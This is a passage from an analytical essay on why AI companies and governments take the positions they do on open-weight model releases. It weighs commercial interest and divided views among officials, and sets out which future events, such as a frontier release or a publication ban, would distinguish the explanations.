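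A third group explains these positions almost entirely by commercial interest. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that Zuckerberg's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Huang's campaign for open weights likewise suits Nvidia, which sells chips. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from closed models, and Reuters found their executives sceptical of open ones. Commercial interest predicts Meta's two changes of policy better than any belief about AI does.

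The companies may still be sincere, since companies tend to be run by people who believe in what they sell, and an executive can profit from a release and also think it harmless. But because the companies have a commercial interest in releasing their models, a release is almost no evidence of what they believe, as the 53 percent in the table indicates. Commercial interest does not explain the conduct of officials, except through lobbying.

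Finally, officials and companies may believe different things, and officials may disagree among themselves. In the summer of 2026, one part of the Commerce Department shut down two models because of the danger that they would spread, while the national cyber director wanted the whole world to adopt American open models. Two House committee chairmen want the government to help build open models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal work. Anyone who describes what "Washington" believes about AI is averaging over these views. This explanation is almost certainly true as far as it goes, but it is too broad, since it would fit any inconsistency.

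### What would tell the readings apart

Most of what has happened so far is about equally likely under all four readings, but a few events would be more likely under some than others. The fourth column describes what to expect if commercial interest drives developers.

| Event | If leaders do not see AI as decisive | If they think only trailing models harmless | If commercial interest decides | If officials and firms disagree |
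|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes the best model in the world while selling access to it | possible | very unlikely | unlikely | possible, and officials object |
| A company keeps an old model closed after open rivals have passed it and it has stopped earning | unlikely | unlikely | likely if it fears distillation | no bearing |
| The government bans publication above a level of general ability | very unlikely | likely | unlikely if developers lobby well | likely, and developers object |
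| The government lets a company publish a frontier model without protest | likely | very unlikely | likely if developers lobby well | unlikely |

Releasing a frontier model would reveal the most about a company's beliefs if the company lost money by doing so. If OpenAI or Anthropic released the weights of its best model while customers were still paying for it, commercial interest could not explain the decision. An observer could then take something like the 94 percent at face value, unless the company was trying to prevent a monopoly. The same release would reveal less if the company did not sell access to its models, as was the case with Meta in 2024.

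A ban would be strong evidence about what officials believe. If they would impose one with probability 0.6 if they held the superweapon view and 0.05 if they held the general-purpose view, an observer who started out undecided should, after a ban, put the probability that they hold the general-purpose view at about 8 percent. But the strength of the evidence would depend on the ban's wording. A rule against publishing models that help people make pathogens would show only that officials think such models are dangerous, as nearly everyone does. A rule against publishing any model above a certain general ability, because rivals might use it, would show that they see AI itself as a strategic asset.

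Officials have not banned open-weight releases, but this is weaker evidence of their views than it seems, because they have had little occasion to impose a ban. The nearest case is again Llama 3.1. The NTIA advised against restrictions a week after Meta published it, which is moderate evidence that the Biden administration did not consider a model of that class decisive. Under Trump, American companies have published only models that were months behind the frontier.

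Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing their best models, that would be evidence that Chinese officials consider the weights worth guarding, or at least worth charging for. It would also remove the easiest excuse for American releases, because someone who believes in the superweapon view can publish American weights with a clear conscience as long as an equally capable Chinese model is free to download. Without such a model, each American release would give rivals something they could not otherwise get, so a company that still published, or a government that encouraged it, would reveal much more about its beliefs.
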